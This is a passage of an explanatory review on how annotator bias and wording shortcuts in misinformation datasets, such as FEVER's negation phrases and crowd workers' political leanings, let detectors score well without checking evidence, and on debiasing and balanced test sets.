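# Annotator bias and text shortcuts in misinformation datasets, and what detectors learn from them

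## How misinformation datasets get their labels, and how a shortcut enters

Researchers in misinformation detection try to build software that separates false or misleading posts, news items, pictures and videos from accurate ones. Most of this work uses misinformation datasets, which are collections of items that each have a label such as "true" or "false". Researchers train a detector, a model that classifies items as misinformation or not, on one part of the dataset and use another part to measure how often the detector agrees with the labels. Some newer detectors are general-purpose AI models that researchers prompt without any training on the dataset, but they measure agreement with the labels in the same way.

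Many items combine several modalities, or kinds of input, such as text, images, video and audio. A post might pair a sentence about a flood with a photograph of a flooded street. The falsehood may be in the sentence, in the photograph, or only in the pairing, as when the photograph is genuine but ten years old. If the text alone predicts the label, a detector can score well without using the photograph, so its score is poor evidence that it can check photographs. How the text comes to predict the label depends a good deal on who assigned the label and what that person saw when labeling.

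### What the labeller looks at

Professional fact-checks are the most trusted source of labels. Fact-checking organisations publish an article with a verdict, and many add ClaimReview, a standard markup that lets software extract the claim and the rating. *VeriTaS* (Rothermel, Kornmann and colleagues, 2026) collected about 398,000 such reviews as raw material for a benchmark of 25,000 claims. The fact-checker may have traced the picture, searched for other reports and consulted records, but the people who build the dataset mostly look at the resulting article. *AMMeBa* (Dufour, Pathak and colleagues, 2024) had 83 raters work through 135,838 fact-checks, and told them to treat each fact-check as the truth and make no editorial judgements of their own. This rule sensibly stops raters from overruling specialists, but it also means that the label covers only the question the fact-checker took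 up, which may have concerned the claim and hardly touched the picture.

Fact-checkers also choose to check claims that look false. Only about 0.3% of the reviews that Rothermel and colleagues processed yielded claims that were acceptable as presented. Anyone who wants a balanced dataset therefore has to find or make the true items elsewhere.

Labels also come from annotators, the paid or volunteer people who label a dataset's items. What they see depends on the task. For *Images and Misinformation in Political Groups* (2020), three professional journalists helped label 2,500 images from WhatsApp groups in India. They could see the chat where someone had shared each image, which mattered because a picture that is harmless in one conversation can mislead in another. They could also run a reverse image search to find where else an image had appeared.

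Volunteer labels come with fewer guarantees. *Evidence Triangulation for Multimodal Fact-Checking in the Wild* (Papadopoulos, Chrysidis and colleagues, 2026) presents a dataset of 5,704 posts with labels from Community Notes, the system on X in which users attach corrections to posts and vote on whether the corrections help. One post showed a speaker behind a bulletproof screen and joked that "they froze him in an ice cube". A volunteer added a note giving the date of the picture, and the dataset labels the post as misinformation, although only 7 of 192 voters found the note helpful. The team uses such votes to select test items with more reliable labels.

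Good annotation of this kind is hard to get at scale. *MMMMM*, a 2026 study of multilingual misinformation, lists what crowd workers would often need: fluency in a particular language, familiarity with local politics and culture, knowledge of a field such as health, and sustained attention. The study instead uses an AI model that reads both images and text to label the data. A human annotator who lacks the background or the time may well rely on whatever is quickest to judge, which will often be the caption.

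Weak labels come from an item's source, such as its publisher or the forum where it appeared, and nobody judges the item itself. For *Yesterday's News*, Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2024) assembled 4.2 million articles from 488 publishers and gave each article its publisher's reliability rating from Media Bias/Fact Check, a volunteer-run database. Unreliable outlets also print accurate stories, so some labels are wrong, but the researchers accept this noise to get scale and variety. Fakeddit, a large collection of Reddit posts, similarly takes its labels from the forum where each post appeared.

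Constructed labels also need no judgement, but for a better reason. The dataset's makers know the correct label because they made the item. They might pair a true caption with a genuine photograph of something else, which gives an out-of-context pair, or replace a name, place or date in a correct caption. However, the altered item may not resemble the misinformation that people actually spread.

### Three routes from the words to the label

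Text can predict the label because annotators judged items by their words, because the fact-check concerned a claim whose image was incidental, or because someone collected or wrote the true and false items differently. All three can give a text-only detector the same high score, but they call for different remedies.

Labelling an item from its words alone is a form of annotator bias, a systematic tendency for labels to depart from what the evidence supports or to depend on only part of it. It is hard to detect afterwards because a label looks the same in the data file whether the annotator spent ten minutes on the photograph or never opened it. Evidence of it has to come from the instructions, the annotation screen or a fresh check of the items. The words may also contain too little information to support a label. In *A Guide to Misinformation Detection Data and Evaluation*, Thibault, Curtis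 and colleagues (2024) asked eight expert annotators whether short claims from 29 datasets contained enough information to be assessed. Every annotator found that at least half of the claims could not be validly assessed without a search for outside evidence. They give the example "The senator said the earth is flat", which nobody can check without knowing which senator is meant. An annotator who labels such an item from its wording is guessing or reacting to how it sounds.

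When the image is incidental, the label may still be correct. *VERITE* (Papadopoulos, Koutlis and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a claim about dead people turning up to vote, illustrated with a picture on the same theme. The fact-checker found the claim itself false, so a good text-only detector would be enough to catch it. The paper calls such an item asymmetric misinformation, because the falsehood lies in one modality and the other only accompanies it.

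Dufour and colleagues drew a similar line. They counted a claim as media-based if removing its image, video or audio would make it incoherent or much less effective, take away its evidence, or eliminate the claim altogether. About 80% of recent fact-checked claims met that standard, but a claim can meet it without requiring a detector to analyse the picture. A photograph can make a false claim far more persuasive without being needed to recognise that the claim is false. The media-based group also includes images that contain only a written claim, which a detector could assess from the extracted text alone. The judgement is also partly subjective, as the team acknowledges, and its raters reached consensus only after several rounds of trial labelling.

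A label based on the text alone can be correct. Lin, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Modality Bias*, give the example "Adolf Hitler comes back to life", which an annotator could rightly reject whatever image came with it. Text also tends to convey more of the story than images do. *Enhancing Multimodal Misinformation Detection by Replaying the Whole Story* (2025) reports that detectors usually lose little accuracy without the original image and much more without the original text. It attributes the difference to text describing a whole event while an image shows part of a scene. That explanation is plausible, but the accuracy figures alone cannot establish it, because detectors would show the same pattern if the annotators had ignored the images or if the false items had their own vocabulary.

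Differences in how texts were collected or written can't be justified as cues, since they have nothing to do with truth. Thibault and colleagues trained a simple classifier on only the 40 most frequent words in each dataset, and flagged six collections of claims and six of longer texts in which those words predicted the label far too well. In one of them, TruthSeeker2023, nearly all tweets that mention politicians are labelled "false", and only those containing "Trump" have more varied labels. Words such as "pfizer" and "michigan" consistently go with "false", and "marijuana" and "wealth" with "true". A detector trained on these tweets can learn to treat a politician's name as a sign that a tweet is false.

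Several common practices in dataset building introduce shortcuts. Fact-checkers supply few true items, so many dataset makers take theirs from a handful of mainstream publishers. Verhoeven and colleagues point out that a detector then only has to tell a few house styles apart. They see the same danger when people create false items by editing true ones, since the editors' style differs from that of the original writers. Rothermel and colleagues found that the raw claim text in ClaimReview often reveals the verdict, so they had AI models rewrite it. They also used AI models to turn false claims into corrected ones for the true half, then discarded 23% of the corrections because they didn't read like something a person would share. The remaining corrections gave the detectors they tested no noticeable advantage, though the team warns that some are still wordy enough for a detector to exploit.

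### Shortcuts, and two ways to look for them

A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in one dataset but has no bearing on whether the item is true. The idea comes from machine learning more broadly. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) define shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under more demanding conditions. They trained a small network to distinguish pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement but dropped to random guessing when the positions changed, because it had learned location and ignored shape. Both features predicted the label in the training pictures, so the network had no basis for telling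 which one the researchers intended it to use.

In misinformation datasets, a post's tone, topic or style might play the same role as location. *Truth over Tricks* (Wan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) studies all three, along with perplexity, a measure of how predictable the wording is to a language model. A claim's obvious absurdity is not a shortcut, because it bears on whether the claim is true.

Unimodal bias occurs when a detector using one modality matches or beats one using all of them on a task meant to require several. Researchers look for it in two main ways. One is a text-only baseline, a detector given only the words, whose score shows how much of the task can be done without images or video. The other is a modality-drop test, which removes one modality from the input of a detector that uses all of them and measures how much its performance falls.

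Researchers have long used text-only baselines to test AI models that answer questions about pictures. *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"* (Brown, Yang and colleagues, 2025) shows that a model can do well on such a baseline either because of what it already knows or because it has learned patterns in the test's own questions. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, correctly answered 52.3% of the multiple-choice questions in MMMU, a test of specialist knowledge, without seeing the images. Training a smaller language model on the text of other MMMU questions barely changed that model's text-only score, which suggests that GPT-4o relied on prior knowledge. The same kind of training raised the smaller model's text-only score from 24.7 to 42.7 on VSI-Bench, where templates generate questions about objects and rooms in videos, and over half the counting questions have the answer "2".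 Similarly, a misinformation detector that uses the fact that Hitler is dead relies on prior knowledge, while one that rates any tweet naming a politician as less credible relies on a pattern in its dataset.

Modality-drop tests, which remove either the text or the images, show that detectors do not always rely most on text. Sharma and Patil (2026), in *What Improves Multimodal Misinformation Detection?*, compared 225 detector designs on each of three image-text benchmarks. On average, removing the images lowered accuracy by 16.93 percentage points, and removing the text lowered it by 5.78. The largest drop from removing images, 26.62 points, was on MiRAGeNews, a collection of AI-generated news. Those detectors clearly relied on the images, but the size of the drop does not show whether they compared each image with its caption or only learned what generated images look like.

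Papadopoulos and colleagues found that removing images lowered their detector's macro-F1 on the Community Notes posts from 63.10 to 57.62. Macro-F1 is an accuracy-like score that weights both labels equally. On the posts where at least 90% of voters had found the note helpful, the score fell from 70.83 to 58.32. The images seem to have mattered more where the labels were more reliable, though that subset has only 120 posts.

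### An invented example

Suppose a dataset contains 100 posts, each with a caption and a photograph, half labeled "true" and half "false". The annotators label 70 posts from the caption alone and get 10 of them wrong. For the other 30, they study the photograph and label every post correctly.

A detector that has learned to copy the annotators' rule for captions and guesses on the rest would match all 70 caption-based labels and, on average, 15 of the other 30, for a total of 85. It would be right on only 75 items, 60 of the 70 and 15 of the 30. A detector that is always right would match only 90 labels, because the annotators made 10 mistakes.

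| Detector | Agrees with the label | Is actually right |
|---|---|---|
| Copies the caption rule, guesses on the other 30 | 85 | 75 |
| Copies the caption rule, reads the photograph correctly on the other 30 | 100 | 90 |
| Always right | 90 | 100 |

The real gap of 25 points between the first detector and the perfect one shrinks to 5 when they are scored against the annotators' labels. The detector that reproduces the annotators' judgements, mistakes included, scores highest, above the one that makes no mistakes. Training a detector further on these labels would push it towards the wrong answer on 10 posts.

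Both tests measure how well the words predict the labels, so they can't show whether the labels are correct. In this example, a text-only baseline scores 85, and removing the photographs lowers the top-scoring detector's score by 15 points. Both results would be the same if all 70 claims really could be judged from their captions and the annotators had made no mistakes on them. The caption-copying detector, however, would then be right on 85 posts instead of 75. To find the 10 wrong labels, someone has to check the posts against the photographs and outside evidence.

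## Crowd workers who judge truth from statements and headlines

In the invented example, annotators who read only the captions got one label in seven wrong. Studies of real annotators show how such mistakes arise and in which direction annotators tend to err. Most of these studies use only text and rely on crowd workers, people who do short paid tasks through online marketplaces such as Amazon Mechanical Turk.

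### Ratings of politicians' statements

La Barbera, Roitero and colleagues (2020), in *Crowdsourcing truthfulness*, asked US workers to rate 120 statements by US politicians that journalists at the fact-checking site PolitiFact had already checked. Ten workers rated each statement on PolitiFact's six-level scale, and the study repeated the exercise with a 100-level scale. Workers also had to give a web address as evidence and write a short justification. They rated politicians from their own party more leniently, and tended to trust statements that fitted their beliefs even when PolitiFact had marked them false.

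The averaged ratings still followed PolitiFact's verdicts fairly well, perhaps partly because workers could look the verdicts up. La Barbera, Soprano and colleagues report in *Fact-Checking at Scale with Crowdsourcing* (2023) that over 70% of the evidence in the 2020 study came from PolitiFact's website.

In *Can The Crowd Identify Misinformation Objectively?*, Roitero, Soprano and colleagues (2020) had about 600 US workers rate 120 PolitiFact statements and 60 statements by Australian politicians that RMIT ABC Fact Check had assessed. The workers used a search engine that left out both fact-checkers' sites, so they could not look up the verdicts there. They saw each statement with the speaker's name and the year, and had to supply a rating and a link. Ten workers rated each statement on each of three scales, with 3, 6 and 101 levels.

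Individual workers agreed very little. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for agreement no better than chance, was between 0.066 and 0.131. Averaging the ten ratings helped, but the averages still could not separate neighbouring levels such as "false" and "pants on fire", PolitiFact's label for the most blatant falsehoods. When the researchers merged PolitiFact's six levels into two, the truer statements as a group got clearly higher ratings.

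The crowd labels were still wrong for many individual statements. La Barbera, Maddalena and colleagues (2024), in *Crowdsourced Fact-checking*, put the accuracy of these labels at 57.1% for a true-or-false decision, compared with 84.1% for the 2020 study in which workers could consult PolitiFact. They suggest that long tasks, old statements and poor-quality work on Mechanical Turk may explain low scores in this line of research. The 2020 workers' access to PolitiFact's answers is another likely reason for the gap.

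Roitero and colleagues also gave each worker a discernment score, which measures how well the worker separated true statements from false ones relative to other workers. Liberals averaged 0.245 and conservatives −0.208. Workers who opposed a wall on the US southern border averaged 0.173, and those who supported it −0.377. Scores varied widely within each political group, so these averages are a poor guide to any one annotator's score. Scores did not differ significantly by the party workers identified with.

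Draws, La Barbera and colleagues (2022), in *The Effects of Crowd Worker Biases in Fact-Checking Tasks*, looked for the causes of such errors. They first searched for patterns in the ratings that Soprano, Roitero and colleagues (2021) had collected on the same 180 statements for *The Many Dimensions of Truthfulness*. They then registered their hypotheses before gathering 2,200 new judgements from US workers.

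The team converted all ratings to −1, 0 or 1. On average, workers rated statements 0.33 higher than the experts did. Some of this gap may come from the conversion, because a worker's mild agreement with a half-true statement became a 1 while the expert's rating became a 0. Workers tended to overrate statements by speakers they liked and underrate statements by speakers they disliked, with a modest correlation of 0.25. More confident workers made larger errors.

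Draws and colleagues found no evidence that workers favoured statements from their own party, but they say their data do not settle the question. The 2020 PolitiFact study had found such favouritism. So did a 2023 registered report, *Understanding belief in political statements using a model-driven experimental approach*, in which people were more likely to believe statements that agreed with their politics, whether or not the statements were true.

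The American workers overrated statements from the Australian Labor Party by 0.51 and those from the Australian Liberal Party by only 0.08. Party loyalty is unlikely to explain the difference, since few of the workers can have had strong feelings about either party. They may have been reacting to the topics or the wording.

### Errors that averaging removes, and errors that it leaves

These biases affect the labels when dataset makers combine the workers' ratings. If most workers like a particular politician, that politician's false statements are more likely to be labelled "true", and a detector can learn to associate the name with true statements. Similarly, if most workers share a political leaning, one party's favourite words can come to predict the label. A general habit of overrating is most likely to cause wrong labels near the cutoff between "true" and "false", where a small change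 in the rating changes the label.

Averaging workers' answers reduces independent errors, because slips and guesses that differ from one worker to the next tend to cancel out. *Pre-screening workers to overcome bias amplification in online labour markets*, a study of reasoning errors among online workers, explains this with the Condorcet jury theorem. If each member of a group is more likely to be right than wrong, and they decide independently, then the majority is also more likely to be right, and larger groups do better. But errors that most workers share don't cancel out, so an appealing wrong answer can win the vote.

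Suppose a statement deserves 40 on a truth scale from 0 to 100, and a dataset labels a statement "true" if its average rating is above 50. Each worker's rating has an independent error drawn from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 20 points. Workers in one crowd make only this error, while those in another also add 15 points each because the speaker is likeable.

| Workers | Standard deviation of the average | Chance of the wrong label, independent error only | Chance of the wrong label, with 15 shared points |
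|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 points | 31% | 60% |
| 4 | 10 points | 16% | 69% |
| 25 | 4 points | under 1% | 89% |
| 100 | 2 points | practically 0% | 99% |

In the second crowd, the average settles at 55, and adding workers increases confidence in the wrong label. If half the workers added 15 points and the other half subtracted 15, the two biases would cancel. This is a good reason to recruit a politically balanced crowd, but balance doesn't correct an error that both sides make. For example, when the falsehood is in a photograph and workers see only the caption, workers on both sides lack the evidence they need to detect it.

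How ratings are combined also matters. Roitero and colleagues found that taking the most common answer labelled too many false statements as true. They did not see this problem when they used the mean. In *The Magnitude of Truth*, a newer study of PolitiFact claims, Soprano, Tapu and colleagues (2025) also found that the choice of method significantly affected quality.

### How well a crowd can do with headlines

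Crowds that see only text can come close to professional fact-checkers in judging truth. Allen, Arechar and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds*, used 207 articles from a set selected by Facebook's software, which favoured civic and health topics, likely falsehoods and widely shared posts. They had 1,128 Americans rate 20 articles each from the headline and the lede, or opening lines. Half the raters also saw the publisher's web domain. Three professional fact-checkers researched the same articles.

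The three professional fact-checkers often disagreed. Their accuracy ratings correlated at 0.62 on average, and all three chose the same category for only 49.3% of articles. When laypeople could see the publisher, the average rating of a politically balanced group of eight correlated at 0.58 with the fact-checkers' average. With 22 people, the correlation rose to 0.66.

Allen and colleagues point out that the crowd's correlation of 0.66 with the fact-checkers' average rating is significantly higher than the fact-checkers' agreement with each other. This comparison slightly favors the crowd, because the average of three professional ratings contains less random error than a single one. By the standard formula, a fourth fact-checker who correlated at 0.62 with each of the others would correlate at about 0.72 with their average. The 22 laypeople came close to that without doing any research,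 and Allen and colleagues put the cost of ratings from ten people at about 90 cents an article.

Groups of 26 raters who knew each article's publisher would rate a randomly chosen true article above a randomly chosen untrue one 86% of the time. They did better on articles where the three fact-checkers agreed than on the rest. Individual raters often got articles wrong, so the result supports using labels from groups but not from a single annotator.

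This result is a serious challenge to the worry about text-only labelling, because the headline and opening lines of these articles contained enough information to predict what a researcher would conclude. However, the team had first dropped 299 of Facebook's 796 articles because neither the headline nor the lede made a factual claim. That was reasonable for a study of headlines, but the result doesn't cover posts whose claim is elsewhere, such as in a picture.

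This kind of agreement can also hide a shared error. If every layperson rated every article 15 points too high, neither the correlation with the fact-checkers nor the crowd's ranking of the articles would change. The best cut-off for calling an article true was slightly above the middle of the scale, as one would expect if the raters were a little generous.

Agreement also doesn't show how the raters reached their answers. Some may have known the facts, while others may have noticed a sensational tone. Allen and colleagues describe most of the headlines as implausible, so raters who distrusted anything that sounded odd would have done quite well. That habit would fail on a false story written in sober language, and a detector trained on the raters' labels could learn the same habit.

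La Barbera and colleagues investigated in 2024 why some crowds do much better than others. They list an accuracy of 82.6% for the headline study, but that figure covers only articles on which all three fact-checkers agreed. Accuracy on the others was 74.2%. They then reran the politicians' statements task with 120 recent statements, a shorter questionnaire, a clearer interface and 200 workers from Prolific, a platform with a better reputation for data quality. Agreement with the experts rose significantly, but we can't tell which change helped because they were all made together. They also warn that workers can agree closely with each other on a wrong answer.

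### Pictures that persuade without informing

Annotators who are shown the picture may not use it as evidence. In *Nonprobative photographs (or words) inflate truthiness*, Newman, Garry and colleagues (2012) gave people the names of celebrities and asked them to decide quickly whether a claim about each one was true. The claim was "This famous person is alive" for some people and "This famous person is dead" for others. Some names came with a photograph of the celebrity at work, which was not evidence for either claim. When the name was unfamiliar, people were more likely to answer "true" to either claim if they saw a photograph.

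Short verbal descriptions had a similar effect to photographs. The researchers guessed that both help people "generate pseudo evidence", according to *The Psychologist*, the British Psychological Society's magazine. A follow-up, *The effect of nonprobative photographs on truthiness persists over time* (2013), found that the effect of photographs outlasts the first quick judgement.

The effect also appears with general knowledge. In *Truthiness and falsiness of trivia claims depend on judgmental contexts*, Newman, Garry and colleagues (2015) report that people more often believed that macadamia nuts are in the same evolutionary family as peaches when they saw the claim with a photograph of a bowl of macadamias. However, the effect disappeared when each person saw only claims with photographs or only claims without them. An annotator whose posts all have pictures may therefore be less swayed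 by them than one who sees a mixture. In a mixed dataset, a decorative photograph could make annotators more likely to label a false claim "true", and a detector could then learn to treat illustrated posts as more trustworthy.

These experiments resemble the comparison a dataset maker would want, because people judged the same claims with and without a photograph. But the photographs were only decoration, whereas in a real post the photograph may be the evidence or the false part. A closer test would give whole posts to one group of annotators and only the captions to another, then compare both sets of labels with verdicts based on research. Without those verdicts, matching labels would not show whether the images were irrelevant or the annotators had ignored them.

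### Remedies aimed at the annotator

Dataset makers can require annotators to look for evidence before they decide. The workers in the study by Roitero and colleagues had to supply a link, and they most often chose Wikipedia or YouTube. None went beyond the first page of search results. In their 2024 rerun, La Barbera and colleagues made workers read the statement, search and pick a source before the rating questions appeared. Such rules make it harder for workers to answer on instinct, but the 2020 study shows that their search can end with someone else's verdict. A text search also checks only the claim. A photograph needs a reverse image search, and a video needs a procedure that makes the annotator watch it.

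Another remedy is to hide details that trigger a bias. Draws and colleagues recommend leaving out the speaker's name and party where they aren't needed, but annotators often need them to check the claim. Hiding the source can also reduce accuracy, since the laypeople in the headline study agreed slightly more with fact-checkers when they could see the publisher.

Annotators can also rate their own confidence, which helps separate guesses from firm judgements. But Draws and colleagues found that more confident workers were less accurate, so giving their votes extra weight could make the labels worse.

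Cook, Grimshaw and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Annotator Reliability Assessment and Sample Weighting for Knowledge-Based Misinformation Detection*, combine confidence ratings with repeated labelling in a framework called EffiARA. Six computer science students compared posts on X with known false claims about the war in Ukraine. They marked each post as repeating the claim, debunking it or doing neither, and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. All the material was text. About a third of the posts received labels from two students, and the rest from only one. After a two-week break, the students relabelled half of the posts they had labelled alone.

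The framework turns these repeats into a reliability score for each annotator:

reliability = λ × agreement with oneself + (1 − λ) × average agreement with others

λ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets the balance, and the main experiments used 0.5. The team scaled the scores to average 1 and used them to weight each annotator's labels in training. They also turned confidence into soft labels, which give a probability instead of a yes or no. With two possible labels, a confidence of 5 becomes 100%, 3 becomes 75% and 1 becomes 50%.

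Compared with ordinary training, the full method raised the macro-F1 of two language models, TwHIN-BERT from 0.699 to 0.740 and Llama-3.2-1B from 0.738 to 0.756. The second gain could easily be chance, and even the first needs to be replicated on other datasets. The final reliability scores ranged only from 0.959 to 1.038, so the most reliable student counted about 8% more than the least reliable. An adjustment this small probably wouldn't usually make much difference.

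A reliability score based on agreement also cannot detect errors that annotators share. Suppose four annotators judge posts by their captions and a fifth checks the photographs. When a caption misleads, the four agree and the fifth looks unreliable, so the method gives less weight to the only person who is right. Having the annotators label the posts again after two weeks would not reveal the problem, because people who always go by the caption will mostly repeat their earlier labels. Cook and colleagues' test set has the same weakness, since it consists of posts that two annotators labelled the same way with reasonable confidence.

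Test questions with known answers avoid this problem if dataset makers choose them well. Roitero and colleagues included one obviously true and one obviously false statement, which is enough to catch people who click at random. To catch annotators who never look at the picture, the test questions would have to include posts with plausible captions and photographs that contradict them.

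## Wording that gives the label away: FEVER and sixteen text benchmarks

Annotators can get nearly every label right and still produce a dataset that a detector can partly solve from wording alone. This happened with FEVER, a collection of 185,445 claims for training software to check statements against Wikipedia. As Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues describe in *FEVER* (2018), 50 trained annotators built it in two stages. In the first, they took a sentence from the introduction of a popular Wikipedia page, wrote short claims based on it, and then altered those claims by paraphrasing them, negating them, making them more general or more specific, or replacing something in them with a similar or dissimilar thing.

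In the second stage, annotators checked each claim against Wikipedia without knowing which sentence it came from. They marked it as supported, refuted or lacking enough information, and recorded the sentences they used as evidence. The researchers later checked 227 examples and found four wrong labels.

The shortcut arose when annotators wrote the claims. In trials, most of them struggled to negate a claim other than by adding "not". To discourage this, the team made the interface highlight altered claims that contained "not". This may have led some annotators to use other negative phrases instead.

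### Predicting the label without the evidence

Schuster, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Debiasing Fact Verification Models*, trained a classifier on FEVER's claims without the evidence. They used BERT, a language model pretrained on text including Wikipedia. The classifier chose the right label for 61.7% of the claims in FEVER's development set. Always giving the same answer would score 33.3%, and NSMN, then the leading system that used evidence, scored 69.7%.

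Evidence helps a stronger model more. *Elastic weight consolidation for better bias inoculation* (2020) reports that RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, classified 61.5% of claims correctly without evidence and 88.9% with it. But when the researchers left out the claims labelled as lacking enough information, RoBERTa classified 79.1% correctly without evidence.

Some of this success could come from prior knowledge instead of the wording. To estimate how much, Schuster and colleagues trained two versions of an older classifier, InferSent, on the claims alone. One started with word representations learned from a large body of text, which carry some knowledge of the world, and scored 57.3%. The other started with random representations and scored 54.1%. Since the second version learned only from FEVER's claims, most of its advantage over 33.3% must come from patterns in those claims.

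### Finding the give-away phrases

To find the patterns, Schuster and colleagues ranked two-word phrases by local mutual information, which is high for a phrase that is both common and strongly tied to one label:

LMI(w, l) = p(w, l) × log( p(l | w) / p(l) )

Here w is a phrase and l is a label. The first factor, p(w, l), is the number of times w appears in claims labeled l, divided by the number of occurrences of all phrases in the dataset. The share of w's occurrences that are in claims labeled l is p(l | w), and p(l) is the label's overall share. If the phrase is unrelated to the label, the ratio p(l | w) / p(l) is 1 and its logarithm is 0.

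Suppose a dataset has 100,000 phrase occurrences, 20% of them in refuted claims. One phrase occurs 1,000 times, 830 of them in refuted claims. Its score is 0.0083 × log(0.83 / 0.2), or about 0.012 with natural logarithms. Another phrase occurs only twice, both times in refuted claims, so its score is 0.00002 × log(1 / 0.2), or about 0.00003. Ranking by p(l | w) alone would put the rare phrase first, even though a detector could hardly ever use it.

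The top phrase for refuted claims was "did not". In the training data, 83% of its occurrences were in refuted claims, although only about a fifth of all claims were refuted. The share was 90% for "yet to", 88% for "failed to" and 87% for "refused to". These phrases predicted the label just as well on the development set, where 97% of the occurrences of "refused to" were in refuted claims. A detector that relied on them would therefore do well on the usual test.

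Supported claims had weaker clues. For example, 72% of the occurrences of "at least" in the training set were in supported claims, compared with 48% in the development set. Perhaps annotators often used the phrase to make a claim more general, which tends to keep a true claim true.

None of these phrases makes a claim false. A detector that has learned FEVER's wording would lean toward labeling both "Aristotle did not visit Athens" and "Aristotle did not visit Australia" as false, though only the first is.

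### A test set that makes the claim useless by itself

Schuster and colleagues then built a test set in which a claim's wording cannot reveal its label. They started with a claim and its evidence, and wrote a second claim and a second piece of evidence about a contrary fact. The new pair had the same label as the original. Swapping the evidence between the two pairs then gave two more pairs with the opposite label. One of their examples concerns the actor Tim Roth:

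| Claim | Evidence | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Roth is an English actor | Describes him as English | Supported |
| Roth is an American actor | Describes him as American | Supported |
| Roth is an English actor | Describes him as American | Refuted |
| Roth is an American actor | Describes him as English | Refuted |

Each claim appears twice, once as supported and once as refuted. A classifier that reads only the claim has to give the same answer both times, so it is right exactly half the time, whatever phrases it has learned. Knowing that Roth is English doesn't help either, because the label depends on the evidence supplied. A classifier that reads only the evidence also scores 50%, because each piece of evidence appears once with each label.

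The researchers expanded 239 original pairs into 956. They chose originals that NSMN had already classified correctly, so the test did not start from unusually hard cases. Two people who labelled 285 of the pairs agreed with the intended labels 94% of the time.

All three systems scored much lower on this test, even though they had access to the evidence. The table also gives scores after a change to training, which the team did not try on NSMN.

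| System | FEVER development set | Symmetric test | FEVER, after reweighting | Symmetric, after reweighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSMN | 81.8% | 58.7% | – | – |
| ESIM | 80.8% | 55.9% | 76.0% | 59.3% |
| BERT | 86.2% | 58.3% | 84.6% | 61.6% |

The scores are a little above 50%, so the systems made some use of the evidence. Part of the drop may have occurred because the new evidence often contradicts real facts, which could cause errors in a model that has learned those facts from Wikipedia. This is unlikely to be the main cause, because ESIM has much less stored knowledge than BERT and got the lowest score.

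If "did not" mostly appears in refuted claims, the reweighting gives extra weight to the supported and undecided training claims that contain it. This reduced refuted claims' share of the phrase's weighted occurrences from 83% to 35%. Scores on the symmetric test rose by only about three points, and scores on ordinary FEVER fell. Some loss on ordinary FEVER is to be expected, since the phrases still predict the labels in its development set.

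*End-to-End Bias Mitigation by Modelling Biases in Corpora* (2019) improved on this by training a claim-only model alongside the main one. The most successful version multiplies the two models' predictions during training, so the main model gains little from learning what the claim-only model already predicts. This raised accuracy on the symmetric test by 9.8 points.

That method requires researchers to know where the bias is. *Learning from others' mistakes* (2020) instead used a small, weak language model, since a weak model should mostly learn the easy patterns, whatever they are. The improvement was smaller, from 55.1% to 60.0%. In the paper's comparison, the best earlier method scored 66.3% on the symmetric test, 18 points below its own score on ordinary FEVER.

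### The same repair for questions about pictures

Researchers had found a similar problem a few years earlier in visual question answering, where a model answers questions about a picture. In VQA, a popular dataset for this task, people wrote questions while looking at the picture, so they tended to ask about things that were there. Goyal, Khot and colleagues (2016) report in *Making the V in VQA Matter* that answering "yes" to every question that begins "Do you see a" is 87% accurate, and that "tennis" is the right answer to 41% of questions that begin "What sport is".

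To fix this, they showed workers the 24 pictures most like the original for each question and had them pick one for which the question still made sense but the old answer was wrong. Ten other workers then answered the question for the new picture. *Yin and Yang* (2015) had already done something similar for yes-or-no questions about clip-art scenes, which are easier to alter than photographs.

A model that saw only the questions fell from 48.2% on the old data to 41.4% on the balanced data. The best model that also saw the pictures fell from 60.4% to 54.2%. Training that model on a balanced set of the original size raised its score to 56.1%, and training it on the full balanced set, about twice as large, raised it to 59.1%. Balanced training data therefore seems to help, but part of the recovery came from having more data.

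The repair was also incomplete. Workers could find no suitable second picture for 22% of the questions. Photographs of bananas that aren't yellow, for instance, are hard to find. For about 9% of the questions, the new picture had the same answer as the old one. VERITE later applied the same principle to misinformation, under the name modality balancing, by using each image and each caption twice.

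### Claim-only scores on newer datasets

A high claim-only score has become harder to interpret as models have learned more. Thibault and colleagues report that GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, scored 89.2% on FEVER without a web search and 88.6% with one. These are F1 scores, which account for both missed cases and false alarms. GPT-4 had probably learned much of the content of the Wikipedia pages, so it could reach this score without relying on phrases such as "did not".

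FEVER also passed their check for keywords that give away the label. But they first removed stop words, the very common words that researchers often discard before analysing text. Standard lists of stop words include "did" and "not", so the check probably missed FEVER's best-known clue.

Usmanova, Iklassov and colleagues (2026), in *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?*, ran claim-only classifiers on four fact-checking datasets. On ClimateCheck, which pairs social media claims about the climate with scientific abstracts, the best classifier reached 61.8% accuracy. The top two systems from a 2025 fact-checking competition scored lower, even though both search for evidence. On SciFact, a dataset of scientific claims written by experts, the claim-only classifiers stayed below 47%, while one of the competition systems reached 70.2%.

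The ClimateCheck result may reflect patterns in the claims that reveal their labels, as the researchers suggest. But the systems that used evidence also had trouble finding it among 394,000 abstracts. Even with 20 attempts per claim, the best search method found only about a quarter of the relevant ones. The claim-only classifier may therefore have won because the other systems were reading the wrong documents. Separating these explanations would require comparing it with a system given the correct evidence. Across the datasets, supplying correct evidence raised accuracy by 14 to 22 points.

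### Reversing the link in sixteen datasets

FEVER's phrases are easy to recognise once listed. Tone or topic can be just as useful to a detector but harder to spot. Wan and colleagues tested for such cues in 16 text datasets, 14 of them existing collections of rumours, fake news and similar material. They made the other two by turning questions and answers into statements, using wrong answers for the false ones.

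They compared seven detectors. For two of them, the team trained a small classifier on each dataset, using text representations from BERT or from DeBERTa, a newer model of the same kind. Three others, CMTR, DISC and CATCH, used methods that might reduce reliance on irrelevant features. The last two were Llama 3 and Mistral, general-purpose language models that the team simply asked whether the text was true.

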